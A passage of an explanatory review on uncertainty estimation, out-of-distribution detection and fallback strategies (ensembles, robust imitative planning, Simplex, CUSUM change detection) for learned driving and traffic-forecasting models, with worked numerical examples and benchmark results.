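# Uncertainty estimation and conservative fallback in learned driving and traffic models

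## Unfamiliar situations, uncertainty and fallback: the basic ideas

Software that drives cars, simulates traffic or forecasts congestion increasingly relies on models learned from data. These models can perform very well in situations their training data cover and fail without warning in others. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to compute how far a model's output can be trusted. Conservative fallback is the switch to more cautious behaviour, such as slowing or stopping, when that trust is low. Engineers want both because training data cannot cover every situation a vehicle will meet. Both are hard to get right. A monitor that is too sensitive stops cars unnecessarily, and a stopped car can itself put people at risk.

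### An officer at a red light

A driverless car approaches a red light while a police officer in the middle of the junction waves traffic through. The car's planner, the component that chooses its path and speed, learned from recordings of human drivers at ordinary junctions, where a red light nearly always went with a stopped car. So the planner stops the car and keeps it there despite the officer's signal. If the light were green and the officer were holding up a palm to stop traffic, the same learned association would send the car into the junction.

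The software reports no fault in either case. An ordinary program can reject an input that its programmer did not provide for, but a neural network, the usual kind of learned model, is a long sequence of multiplications and other simple operations that turns any input of the right format into an output. Suppose the planner chooses between "stop" and "proceed", and the network gives them raw scores of 5 and 0. A standard last step called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. "Stop" gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰), or about 99.3%. The probabilities of the two options must add up to one, so none is left for "unlike anything in the training data". The officer has the same outline as any other pedestrian and so may barely change the scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*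 (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same problem in networks that label every pixel of a street scene. These networks give unknown objects a known label with high confidence because they have no mechanism for flagging an unknown.

Similar scenes have occurred on real roads. On 20 November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced two recalls, partly because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. The company had already published a video in 2019 of a car obeying an officer's gestures at a junction (Fudzilla, 2019). Police officers describe cars wrongly proceeding as well as wrongly stopping. In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), a report from the US Police Executive Research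 Forum (PERF), Deputy Chief Nicole Jones of San Francisco recalls a Waymo that stopped for her motorcycle officers and then drove around one of them into a motorcade lane. Lieutenant William White of Austin says that the cars freeze when the police close streets.

### What the models learn

A learned planner is usually trained to imitate human drivers. It takes in the recent scene (the map, the signals and the positions of other road users, or raw camera images) and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network until that path is close to the one the recorded human driver took. Some planners instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, using a numerical reward rather than human examples.

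A trajectory predictor forecasts where other road users will move. It uses the last second or two of their motion to produce a few possible futures, each with a probability. Training raises the probability of the future that happened.

A traffic simulator for testing driving software needs models, called simulated agents, to control the other road users. They resemble trajectory predictors, but they run in a loop in which each agent's move becomes part of every agent's next input. Small errors can add up until the simulated traffic reaches states that no recording contains. City-scale forecasting models use coarser data, typically speeds and vehicle counts from road sensors, and learn how current readings relate to those an hour later.

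All of these models learn what usually followed scenes like the current one. If the recordings used to train a simulator contain no officers directing traffic, the simulator will not produce any, and driving software can pass every test in it without encountering one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast of 50% can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variability in the world. For example, a trajectory predictor may give each branch of a fork 50% because drivers split evenly there, and more recordings would not change that forecast. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. The uncertainty at the officer's junction is epistemic, because a model with enough recordings of officers could learn that cars go where the officer points.

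Statistics offers a precise way to make the split. Take many models that fit the training data about equally well, and let each give its own probability p that the car ahead will turn left. Count a left turn as 1 and anything else as 0. Then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between the models

The average of p(1 − p) over the models measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of p between them measures epistemic uncertainty. If every model gives p = 0.5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If half of the models give p = 0 and the other half give p = 1, these values are swapped. The average forecast is 50% in both cases, so a planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish a well-understood fork from an unfamiliar junction. Deep ensembles apply this comparison to sets of separately trained networks.

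Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also call for different reactions. A car facing aleatoric uncertainty, as at a fork, can prepare for either branch by leaving room for both, but when the uncertainty is epistemic, the list of branches may itself be wrong. Hodge and colleagues link aleatoric uncertainty to degraded input, such as a blurred road sign, and epistemic uncertainty to novelty, such as a sign that was never in the data. They note that a vehicle may have to handle the two differently. The pairing is only rough. Fog degrades the input by blurring a sign, but if the training data contain no fog, adding foggy examples would still help.

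### Outside the data and outside the design domain

A situation is out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those in the training data. This is easily confused with leaving the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which the makers of a driving system intend it to operate. People decide on the ODD and write it down, whereas the training distribution is whatever the data happen to contain.

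Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may not have learned the sign from only a few training images. The officer at the red light is a similar case, because a permit to drive in a city centre covers encounters with the city's police, however rarely they appear in the recordings. The training procedure can also fail to fit signs that have plenty of images. The survey counts these as OOD with respect to the model, although a check that only compares new images with the training images could easily accept them as familiar.

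A vehicle can also leave its ODD without meeting a situation that is unfamiliar to its models. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from the engineering association SAE International usually known as J3016, gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD is one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. If that vehicle drives out of the gate onto a street much like those inside, its models may work exactly as before, but it has left its ODD and any safety argument its makers assembled no longer covers it. A map and a clock are enough to detect this, though they would not help in the earlier example of the officer.

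### Score, threshold, response

A runtime monitor checks a model in operation and raises an alarm when the model's output should not be trusted. It computes a score meant to rise as the situation becomes less familiar or the output less reliable. If the score exceeds a threshold, the vehicle carries out a response.

SAE International gives the example of a highway feature whose ODD requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature steers by its map and the car in front, but if they stay faded for longer, it prompts the person in the car to take over. The score here could simply be the time since the last clear line.

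The system can fail at different steps. At the officer's junction, the score may stay low, so the system doesn't treat the situation as unusual. It may flag the situation but choose a poor response, such as waiting when the officer needs the junction clear. Or the choice may be reasonable but the manoeuvre dangerous, as when the car brakes hard with a motorcycle close behind. Anyone explaining a failure therefore has to check separately whether the system noticed the unfamiliar situation, whether it chose its response well, and whether that response was safe.

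A monitor's true alarm rate is the share of bad situations in which it raises an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable situations in which it does. Raising the alarm threshold lowers both rates. Because bad situations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low.

Engineers use the word calibration in two senses. It can mean that stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that when a predictor gives a 70% chance of a turn, the car turns about 70% of the time. A predictor can be calibrated in this sense across a whole city and still be badly wrong at the one junction with an officer, because a single junction has little effect on the average. Calibration can also mean setting a threshold to meet a stated error rate. For example, an engineer might collect the scores from 1,000 situations that the vehicle handled acceptably and set the threshold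 so that 10 of them exceed it. The false alarm rate should then be about 1% on similar roads. Conformal prediction turns procedures like this into formal guarantees.

The true alarm rate is much harder to estimate because it requires examples of failure, which Hodge and colleagues point out are expensive and dangerous to collect. This is one reason to produce failures in a simulator, but simulated failures may not yield the same scores as real ones.

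Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

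An AUROC of 0.875 does not specify the alarm threshold that a vehicle needs. Here, the threshold must be below 0.4 to catch both bad cases, and one good case in four then also triggers the alarm. Hodge and colleagues argue that in safety-critical use, missing few cases matters more than a high AUROC, but too many false alarms slow the system down and lead its operators to distrust it. They recommend writing the requirement as a maximum number of false alarms at a given true alarm rate.

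An unfamiliar situation is not necessarily unsafe. The survey repeats an example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings make such a network very uncertain, though ceiling colour has nothing to do with the task. An alarm in that building would correctly detect that the input differs from the training data, but it wouldn't help the robot avoid collisions.

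The survey sorts dozens of methods for computing scores by whether the detector is part of the model (a "filter") or a separate algorithm around it (a "wrapper"). The main families use the model's own output probabilities, disagreement among several models, distance from the training data or its density nearby, a second network's error in reconstructing the input, statistical tests for gradual drift, explicit rules and reachability checks, and, more recently, comparison through large pretrained models of images and language.

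### Fallbacks and the minimal risk condition

The usual fallbacks, from mildest to strongest, are roughly these:

1. The same planner continues, at a lower speed and with more room around the car.
2. A simpler planner takes over, often one with hand-written rules for keeping the lane and braking.
3. The vehicle asks for remote assistance: staff elsewhere answer its question without steering it. In SAE International's example, a car stops before a large object, and the assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag.
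4. The vehicle asks a person on board to drive.
5. The vehicle pulls over and stops out of traffic.
6. The vehicle stops at once, in its lane.

The entries are ordered by how much of the trip the vehicle gives up, which indicates little about their safety. On a fast road, the last entry may well be the most dangerous.

SAE International uses "fallback" more narrowly, for the response to a system failure or to leaving the ODD. On a literal reading, the officer's junction involves neither, so the definition doesn't require the car to fall back there. Researchers who work on monitors use the word for any switch to more cautious behaviour, which is the more useful sense here.

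A fallback often ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition, which a user or the driving system may bring about to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Systems at Levels 4 and 5 of SAE's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5, must be able to reach that condition without human help. The definition does not specify where the vehicle must stop, so it may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes first, or even return to its depot. The entry *minimal risk condition* in Connected Automated Driving's European glossary gives the examples of a highway vehicle with a minor sensor fault moving to the hard shoulder and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) stopping immediately.

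A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, which seems fair. "Minimal" suggests that no safer state was available, but the definition requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle of the officer's junction with its hazard lights on could qualify, even if an ambulance were waiting behind it.

### The Simplex architecture

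A fallback is only worth having if it is more trustworthy than what it replaces. The best-known design based on this principle is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting method correct but cannot prove anything about a fast one. They run the fast program first, under a guard that allows it to rearrange the list but not to add, delete or change items. A quick pass then checks whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

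Driving and flying lack such a check, because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha instead tests the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system stable from that state, the command may go ahead, and otherwise the system rejects it. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one with control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

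Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the pattern to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. A safety monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a safe one. For a small balancing pendulum, they can calculate a region from which the safe controller is certain to recover. For a wheeled rover, they can't obtain the equations needed for this calculation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

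In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their own variant lets the complex controller return, which a taxi service could hardly do without. But switching rapidly between the two controllers can make a system unstable, so Nesti and colleagues mention remedies such as hysteresis, which requires the score to fall well below the alarm threshold before the complex controller resumes.

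This pattern is harder to apply to road traffic for two reasons. First, the region from which a car can recover depends on what other people do next, and a trajectory predictor may be the only source for that. Second, the monitor checks only the conditions its designers specified. The Waymo that drove around a motorcycle officer in San Francisco may have kept an adequate distance from him throughout, in which case limits on speed and distance like the rover's would not have raised an alarm. An unfamiliarity score could in principle detect such cases. Nesti and colleagues list uncertainty estimation and OOD detection as possible triggers for the switch but leave them to future work.

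## Disagreement among several models: robust imitative planning

One way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is to a model is to train several networks on the same recordings and compare their outputs. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) introduced robust imitative planning (RIP), a planner built around this comparison. Later studies of uncertainty in driving often build on RIP or use it as a baseline.

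RIP's networks form a deep ensemble, a technique that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the members of such an ensemble as sharing one architecture and one set of training data, but each starting from different random weights and receiving the data in a different order. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so the members end up with different weights. Training makes their outputs similar in situations with plentiful recordings, but the outputs can differ elsewhere. RIP treats the size of the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

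### How RIP chooses a path

Each model learns how likely an expert driver is to follow a path y, a series of positions over the next few seconds, in a scene x. For each step, the model takes the scene and the positions so far and outputs a bell curve over the next position. Multiplying the heights of these curves at the path's positions gives the likelihood q(y | x). The planner uses the logarithm of this likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Training raises the likelihood of the paths the expert took.

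The disagreement about a path is the variance of its log-likelihood across the members:

u(y) = variance over k of log qₖ(y | x)

To choose a path, RIP maximises

(aggregate over k of log qₖ(y | x)) + log p(G | y)

The second term is high when the path ends near the goal G, which comes from the navigation system. Without this term, the car would do what experts usually do at that spot, regardless of its destination.

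Filos and colleagues propose two aggregates. The worst-case rule takes the minimum over the models, an idea from robust control. The other rule takes the average. Suppose a car that has never met a roundabout has three candidate paths, all ending equally close to the goal, with these invented log-likelihoods:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
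| A: straight over the central island | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 | 8 |
| B: around the island | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| C: around it the wrong way | −10 | −10 | −1 | −7 | −10 | 18 |

The average rule picks path A and the worst-case rule picks path B. Path A is about 20 times as likely as B under models 1 and 2 (e³ ≈ 20), but about 20 times less likely under model 3. Two models outweigh the third in the average, whereas the worst-case rule uses only each path's lowest score, so one low score is enough to reject a path. The average of logarithms is already fairly cautious, since a very low likelihood from any model lowers it sharply. Averaging the plain likelihoods would pick path C.

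The minimum score across the models is a cautious estimate of how likely an expert would be to take a path, but it doesn't measure the risk of a crash. Hard braking could score badly with every model simply because experts rarely do it. RIP also returns a path however low all the scores are, so on its own it has no way to trigger a stop or hand over control.

### Results on nuScenes and CARNOVEL

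The first test used nuScenes, a set of real recordings from Boston and Singapore, and measured the average distance between the planned path and the one driven. On the Boston recordings, this distance was 3.29 metres for the worst-case rule and 3.39 for the averaging rule. It was 3.64 for a single network of the same type, the deep imitative model (DIM), and 3.87 for the best of three earlier methods. Filos and colleagues point out that they did not control how the organisers had split the data, so this test does not show how well RIP plans in unfamiliar scenes.

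Filos and colleagues therefore built CARNOVEL, a closed-loop benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA. All planners learned from demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. The planners then drove through scenes that the town lacked, including roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right-angled, with ten trials for each pair of start and destination. The baselines included conditional imitation learning, which follows commands such as "turn left", and learning by cheating, in which a camera-based planner learns from a teacher with access to the simulator's internal state. Filos and colleagues also tested the teacher itself and an optimistic version of RIP that takes the maximum over the models. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an infraction.

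| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Learning by cheating, camera | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| Learning by cheating, teacher | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
| DIM (one model) | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| RIP, maximum | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| RIP, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| RIP, minimum | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

DIM and learning by cheating were trained in one town and completed nearly every route of the standard CARLA Challenge in another, so their drop at roundabouts is steep. Both RIP rules did clearly better at roundabouts than the single model, but they still failed on more than half the trips.

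The figures don't settle which rule is better. The standard errors reach 14 percentage points for unusual turns and 23 for the average rule in the busy town. The worst-case rule had 21% to 46% fewer infractions per kilometre than the average rule in three of the four groups, but about seven times as many on hills, and these rates are noisy too. (The paper's text and its table give the rates in units that differ by a factor of 1,000, so only the ratios are usable.)

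To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per model that led to a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before it. They found that RIP's variance gave a useful warning but DIM's likelihood did not. They present this as a graph and state no false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how often a car using the signal would slow down unnecessarily.

### Asking an expert

Adaptive robust imitative planning (AdaRIP) uses the variance to decide when to request a path from an expert. It computes u for the path it has chosen and queries the expert if u exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's path, and the system uses it as a new training example, which should reduce the disagreement at similar places later. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on a validation set to meet a stated rate of missed failures. The threshold is reliable only to the extent that the failures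 in that set resemble the ones on the road.

The expert in the experiments was again CARLA's autopilot. Success on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with more demonstrations. In some of the paper's examples, plain RIP shows high variance but still fails to get through the scene, because it detected the unfamiliar situation but lacked a good response.

Updating a network on a few new examples can also erase what it learned earlier, and AdaRIP needs many examples. Filos and colleagues acknowledge both problems but do not solve them. Finding an expert is another difficulty. A safety driver could demonstrate a path, but a driverless taxi can only call remote assistants, who serve a whole fleet and do not steer. Test-time training is an alternative that updates the planner on the current scene without an expert.

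### The Shifts benchmark

CARNOVEL has a few dozen routes in a simulator. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides a far larger test with real data, including 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian technology company Yandex. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and forecasts where a vehicle will go in the next five. The training scenes all come from Moscow, without rain or snow. The final test set has 26,865 more scenes of that kind and 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in rain, sleet or snow.

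The baselines adapt RIP from planning to forecasting. Each of up to five networks proposes ten paths, every network scores all of them, and the ensemble keeps the five with the best combined scores. In the main results, the uncertainty of a forecast is high when even these five paths have low average scores. This measure differs from the variance that Filos and colleagues used, so the benchmark tests ensembles more directly than it tests disagreement among their members.

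Malinin and colleagues judge an uncertainty score mainly by whether it ranks errors correctly, using error-retention curves. They replace forecasts with the true paths one at a time, from most to least uncertain, which removes the error of each replaced forecast. The curve plots the mean error against the share of forecasts kept, and a smaller area under it is better. The procedure simulates a system that can pass its most uncertain cases to a helper that is always right.

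If four forecasts have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres, the mean error is 2 metres. With an uninformative score, the curve falls in a straight line on average, and the area under it is 1, half the mean error. With a score that ranks the errors perfectly, the mean falls from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the area is about 0.69.

A single network of the type that did better on this measure had a mean error of 1.164 metres and an area of 0.293. An uninformative score would have given an area of 0.582, so one network already ranked its errors well. Five networks lowered the area by 12%, to 0.258, but much of that gain came from better forecasts rather than better ranking, because the mean error also fell by 7%, to 1.082 metres.

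This error measure has a known flaw. At a T-junction where drivers turn left or right, a predictor can lower its expected error by forecasting a path straight ahead, between the two. Malinin and colleagues therefore also use an error based on likelihood, which rewards a model for covering both turns. Using five networks improved the area on that measure for one network type, from 12.91 to 10.57, but worsened it for the other, from 14.32 to 15.16.

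The ensembles could barely distinguish the new cities and weather from dry Moscow. Five networks of the better type had an AUROC of 52.1% and a single one had 52.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A variant that does use disagreement, by subtracting the spread between the networks' scores from their average, reached 51.4%. Yet the five-network ensemble's mean error was 26% higher in the shifted scenes. Malinin and colleagues suggest that ordinary variability in traffic hid the difference. The labels may also explain part of the poor result, because a scene labeled as shifted, such as a car going straight along a road in Ann Arbor, may be familiar to a model trained in Moscow.

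Single networks soon did better than ensembles. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, trained a small extra network to predict the forecast's error from the predictor's internal features. It reached an area of 0.232, against 0.536 for a random ranking and 0.190 for a perfect one. Their predictor had almost the same mean error as the five-network ensemble, so the improvement over the ensemble's 0.258 reflects better ranking here. To detect novel scenes, they fitted a density model to the features of the training scenes and flagged scenes in sparsely filled regions, with an AUROC of 56.8%. The density score ranked errors poorly, and the error estimate barely detected novelty (52.3%), which suggests that a vehicle needs separate scores for error and novelty.

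*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised the AUROC to 71.0%. The method forecasts the second half of a vehicle's observed motion from the first half. Since the second half is already known, the system can compute the forecast error, and its score is how strongly that error would change the network's weights in a training step. A familiar scene still scores higher than a shifted one in about three out of ten pairs.

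### When the models agree and are wrong

RIP depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. In the table of three paths, the worst-case rule avoided the island only because model 3 gave path A a low score. If model 3 had also given it −2, both rules would have chosen A, and the variance of A's scores would have been zero.

Shared training data make such agreement likely in some situations. At the officer's junction, every member has learned to link red lights with stopped cars. Each gives "stay stopped" a high likelihood, whatever its starting weights, so the variance stays low. The algorithm of Filos and colleagues also trains each member on its own random resample of the recordings, but every resample contains the same association.

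Malinin and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the members of an ensemble learn different spurious associations, which partly cancel when the ensemble combines them. That seems right when the data contain several possible shortcuts, but combining models does not help if the same shortcut is the easiest for every network to learn.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined the assumption in image classification. They compared 13 ensembles on familiar test images and on shifted ones, such as images from a different source or with artificial blur. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, but individual members were also less certain there. Among images on which individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. Disagreement therefore added little information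 about the shift beyond a single network's own uncertainty. Using a larger single network also improved predictions on largely the same images as using an ensemble.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that on some sets of unfamiliar images, a standard measure of ensemble disagreement had a false alarm rate at 95% detection that was 30–40% worse than that of a single network's ordinary uncertainty. Computing a detection score for each member and averaging the scores worked better. They think ensembles help because they combine several different detectors, not because the disagreement itself is useful.

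A defender of RIP could answer that planning differs from image classification, and that in CARNOVEL the variance predicted crashes when DIM's likelihood did not. But DIM's likelihood is a weak baseline, as the learned error estimate of Wiederer and colleagues shows. The CARNOVEL success rates also fit the sceptical reading fairly well, because the average rule did about as well as the minimum. Abe and colleagues do not dispute that ensembles have better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than their individual members. That may be reason enough to use an ensemble in a planner, as long as agreement among its members is not taken as proof that a path is safe.

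### Computing cost and recent work

Wiederer and colleagues calculate that running five networks one after another adds 400% to a predictor's runtime, while their two extra modules add 5%. Parallel hardware can avoid the added runtime, but not the extra memory or training. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a driving planner with a different uncertainty method, cites this extra computation as the drawback of ensemble planning. RIP also takes time to search for its path, because it makes many small adjustments and scores each with every model. Filos and colleagues tried choosing from 64 fixed paths instead, which was 20 times faster but performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes, probably because the fixed paths came from the training data.

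Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute for a deep ensemble that avoids training and storing several networks. It runs one network several times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The repeated runs still take time. The two methods can also be combined. In the Shifts tests, three networks with dropout had the smallest retention area of all the RIP variants on the likelihood-based error, at 9.39.

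Ensembles remain in use. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses one to forecast pedestrian positions and splits the variance of the forecasts into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is closer to AdaRIP. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the variation among several output heads in a system that learns by trial and error with expert advice.

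Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, use uncertainty during training rather than on the road. In their simulator, half of the cars are rewarded for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, which is estimated with five dropout runs. The other half learn to drive well among them. On recordings from two datasets not used in training, the resulting planner reached its goal without a collision more often than one with ordinary training (99.12% against 97.97%, and 82.39% against 78.03%). On the dataset it trained on, its raw collision rate was slightly higher, at 2.25% against 1.92%. The finished planner does not compute uncertainty, so it needs no extra computation to run but cannot warn when it is uncertain.

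Marvi and colleagues also found that the most uncertain cars collided, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain ones. This agrees with the Shifts results, where uncertainty ranked errors much better than chance.

The main alternative in recent work is to predict failures from a single planner's internal features. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to recognise the features that precede a failure in CARLA. For failures within two seconds, it reached an AUROC of 0.833, against 0.715 for a monitor that checks whether successive plans are consistent, and it added 2.67% to the runtime. With false alarms limited to at most one frame in 20, it warned of only about half of the failures. Their baselines did not include an ensemble, so the results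 do not show whether disagreement among models would have caught the rest.

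## Tracking the errors of a trajectory predictor over time

An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share, but the behaviour of other road users can reveal it a few seconds later. Suppose a trajectory model predicts that the cars waiting at the officer's red light will stay where they are. If the officer waves them through, the forecast will soon be several metres off. A vehicle makes new forecasts many times a second, and comparing each one with what happened produces a stream of errors that a monitor can track without access to the network's internals.

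The usual measure is the average displacement error, which is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over the steps of the forecast. A single error is weak evidence that the predictor has become unreliable. Drivers hesitate and change their minds, so even a good predictor is often a metre or two off on familiar roads. A long run of errors that are all slightly larger than expected is much stronger evidence, even if each one is within the normal range.

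### The cumulative-sum test

The standard way to detect such a run is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Let f₀ be the distribution of errors in familiar scenes and f₁ the distribution in unfamiliar ones. For an error e, log(f₁(e)/f₀(e)) is positive if e is more typical of unfamiliar scenes and negative if it is more typical of familiar ones. If the errors are independent, the sum of these log ratios over a run measures how much better a change at the start of the run explains the errors than no change.

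The monitor does not know when a change began, so it considers every possible starting step and keeps the largest sum. This takes very little computation. Once a sum falls below zero, starting afresh is better, so the monitor only has to update one number:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log f₁(e_t)/f₀(e_t)), with S₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h.

As an example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their mean shifts from 1 metre to 2. (Real distances cannot be negative, so this is a simplification.) The logarithm then becomes

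[(e − 1)² − (e − 2)²] / 2 = e − 1.5

In these invented errors, the shift happens after step 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| e − 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Before the shift, about one error in 35 is at least 2.9, so even the largest error is not very unusual. But the average step is −0.5 before the shift and +0.5 after it, so S stays near zero in familiar traffic and climbs once the traffic changes.

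### Delay against false alarms

The choice of h depends on how often false alarms are acceptable. Before a change, the ratio f₁(e)/f₀(e) averages 1, so the running product of these ratios behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. The chance that the product ever reaches e^h is at most e^−h. For CUSUM, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a corresponding lower bound of e^h steps on the mean time to a false alarm.

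At ten checks a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so guaranteeing an average of an hour between false alarms requires h = log 36,000, or about 10.5. After the shift, S rises by 0.5 per step and reaches h in about 21 steps, or 2.1 seconds. In that time, a car travels 29 metres at 50 km/h and 70 metres at 120 km/h.

This is still far faster than judging each error separately. To limit false alarms to one an hour, such a monitor would have to ignore every error below about 5 metres. After the shift, only about one error in 800 exceeds that, so the average delay would be around 80 seconds. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weakness of single-observation tests like this to the fact that they lose information from past observations.

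*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how Gary Lorden formalised the trade-off in 1971. He fixed a minimum for the mean time to a false alarm and looked for the test with the shortest average delay in the worst case. He proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. This result assumes that the errors are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

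Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. If a fleet of 1,000 cars is limited to one false alarm an hour in total, h rises to 17.4 and the delay to 3.5 seconds. The size of the shift affects the delay more. If the mean error rises only from 1 to 1.5 metres, the average step is 0.125, even for a test designed for that shift, and the delay for a single car is more than 8 seconds.

### First tests on traffic forecasts

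Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply CUSUM to the errors of trajectory predictors, in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, and recordings from three datasets, NGSIM (US highways), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (dense urban traffic in China). To create unfamiliar scenes with a known starting time, they slightly moved one point in a vehicle's recorded past path, choosing the change to mislead the predictor.

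In one run the change came at step 490, and S passed a threshold of 7 at step 504. That threshold guarantees only that false alarms will be at least about 1,100 steps apart on average, which is less than two minutes at ten checks a second. On ApolloScape, with all methods set to the same mean time to a false alarm, CUSUM took 3 steps to detect the change when it had the full distributions before and after it, and 8 when it had only their means and variances. A test that compared each error with a moving average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50.

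A vehicle on the road will rarely have f₁, because nobody knows in advance how large the errors will be in an unfamiliar scene. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that assumes the errors keep their usual distribution but increase by a fixed amount κ. In the bell-curve example, if the real increase is η, S changes on average by κ(η − κ/2) per step, so it climbs only if κ is less than 2η. Consistent with the formula, when the real increase in their experiment was 2.5, the test worked for κ = 1 and failed for κ = 5 and κ = 10. It is therefore safer to set κ to the smallest increase worth detecting than to guess a typical one.

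### Mode-Aware CUSUM

All of these versions assume that errors in familiar traffic have one fixed distribution. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car driving from a busy city centre to the airport. Both parts of the trip are familiar, but forecasts are poor among pedestrians and cyclists and become accurate on the highway, so a threshold that suits one part will be wrong for the other.

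Guo and Su found that the errors in all three datasets formed two overlapping groups, a low mode and a high mode. The high mode accounted for 6% of GRIP++'s errors on the highway recordings and 42% of FQA's on ApolloScape. Switches between the modes did not coincide with visible changes in the number of road users, their speeds or the appearance of the scene, so the monitor has to infer the mode from the errors.

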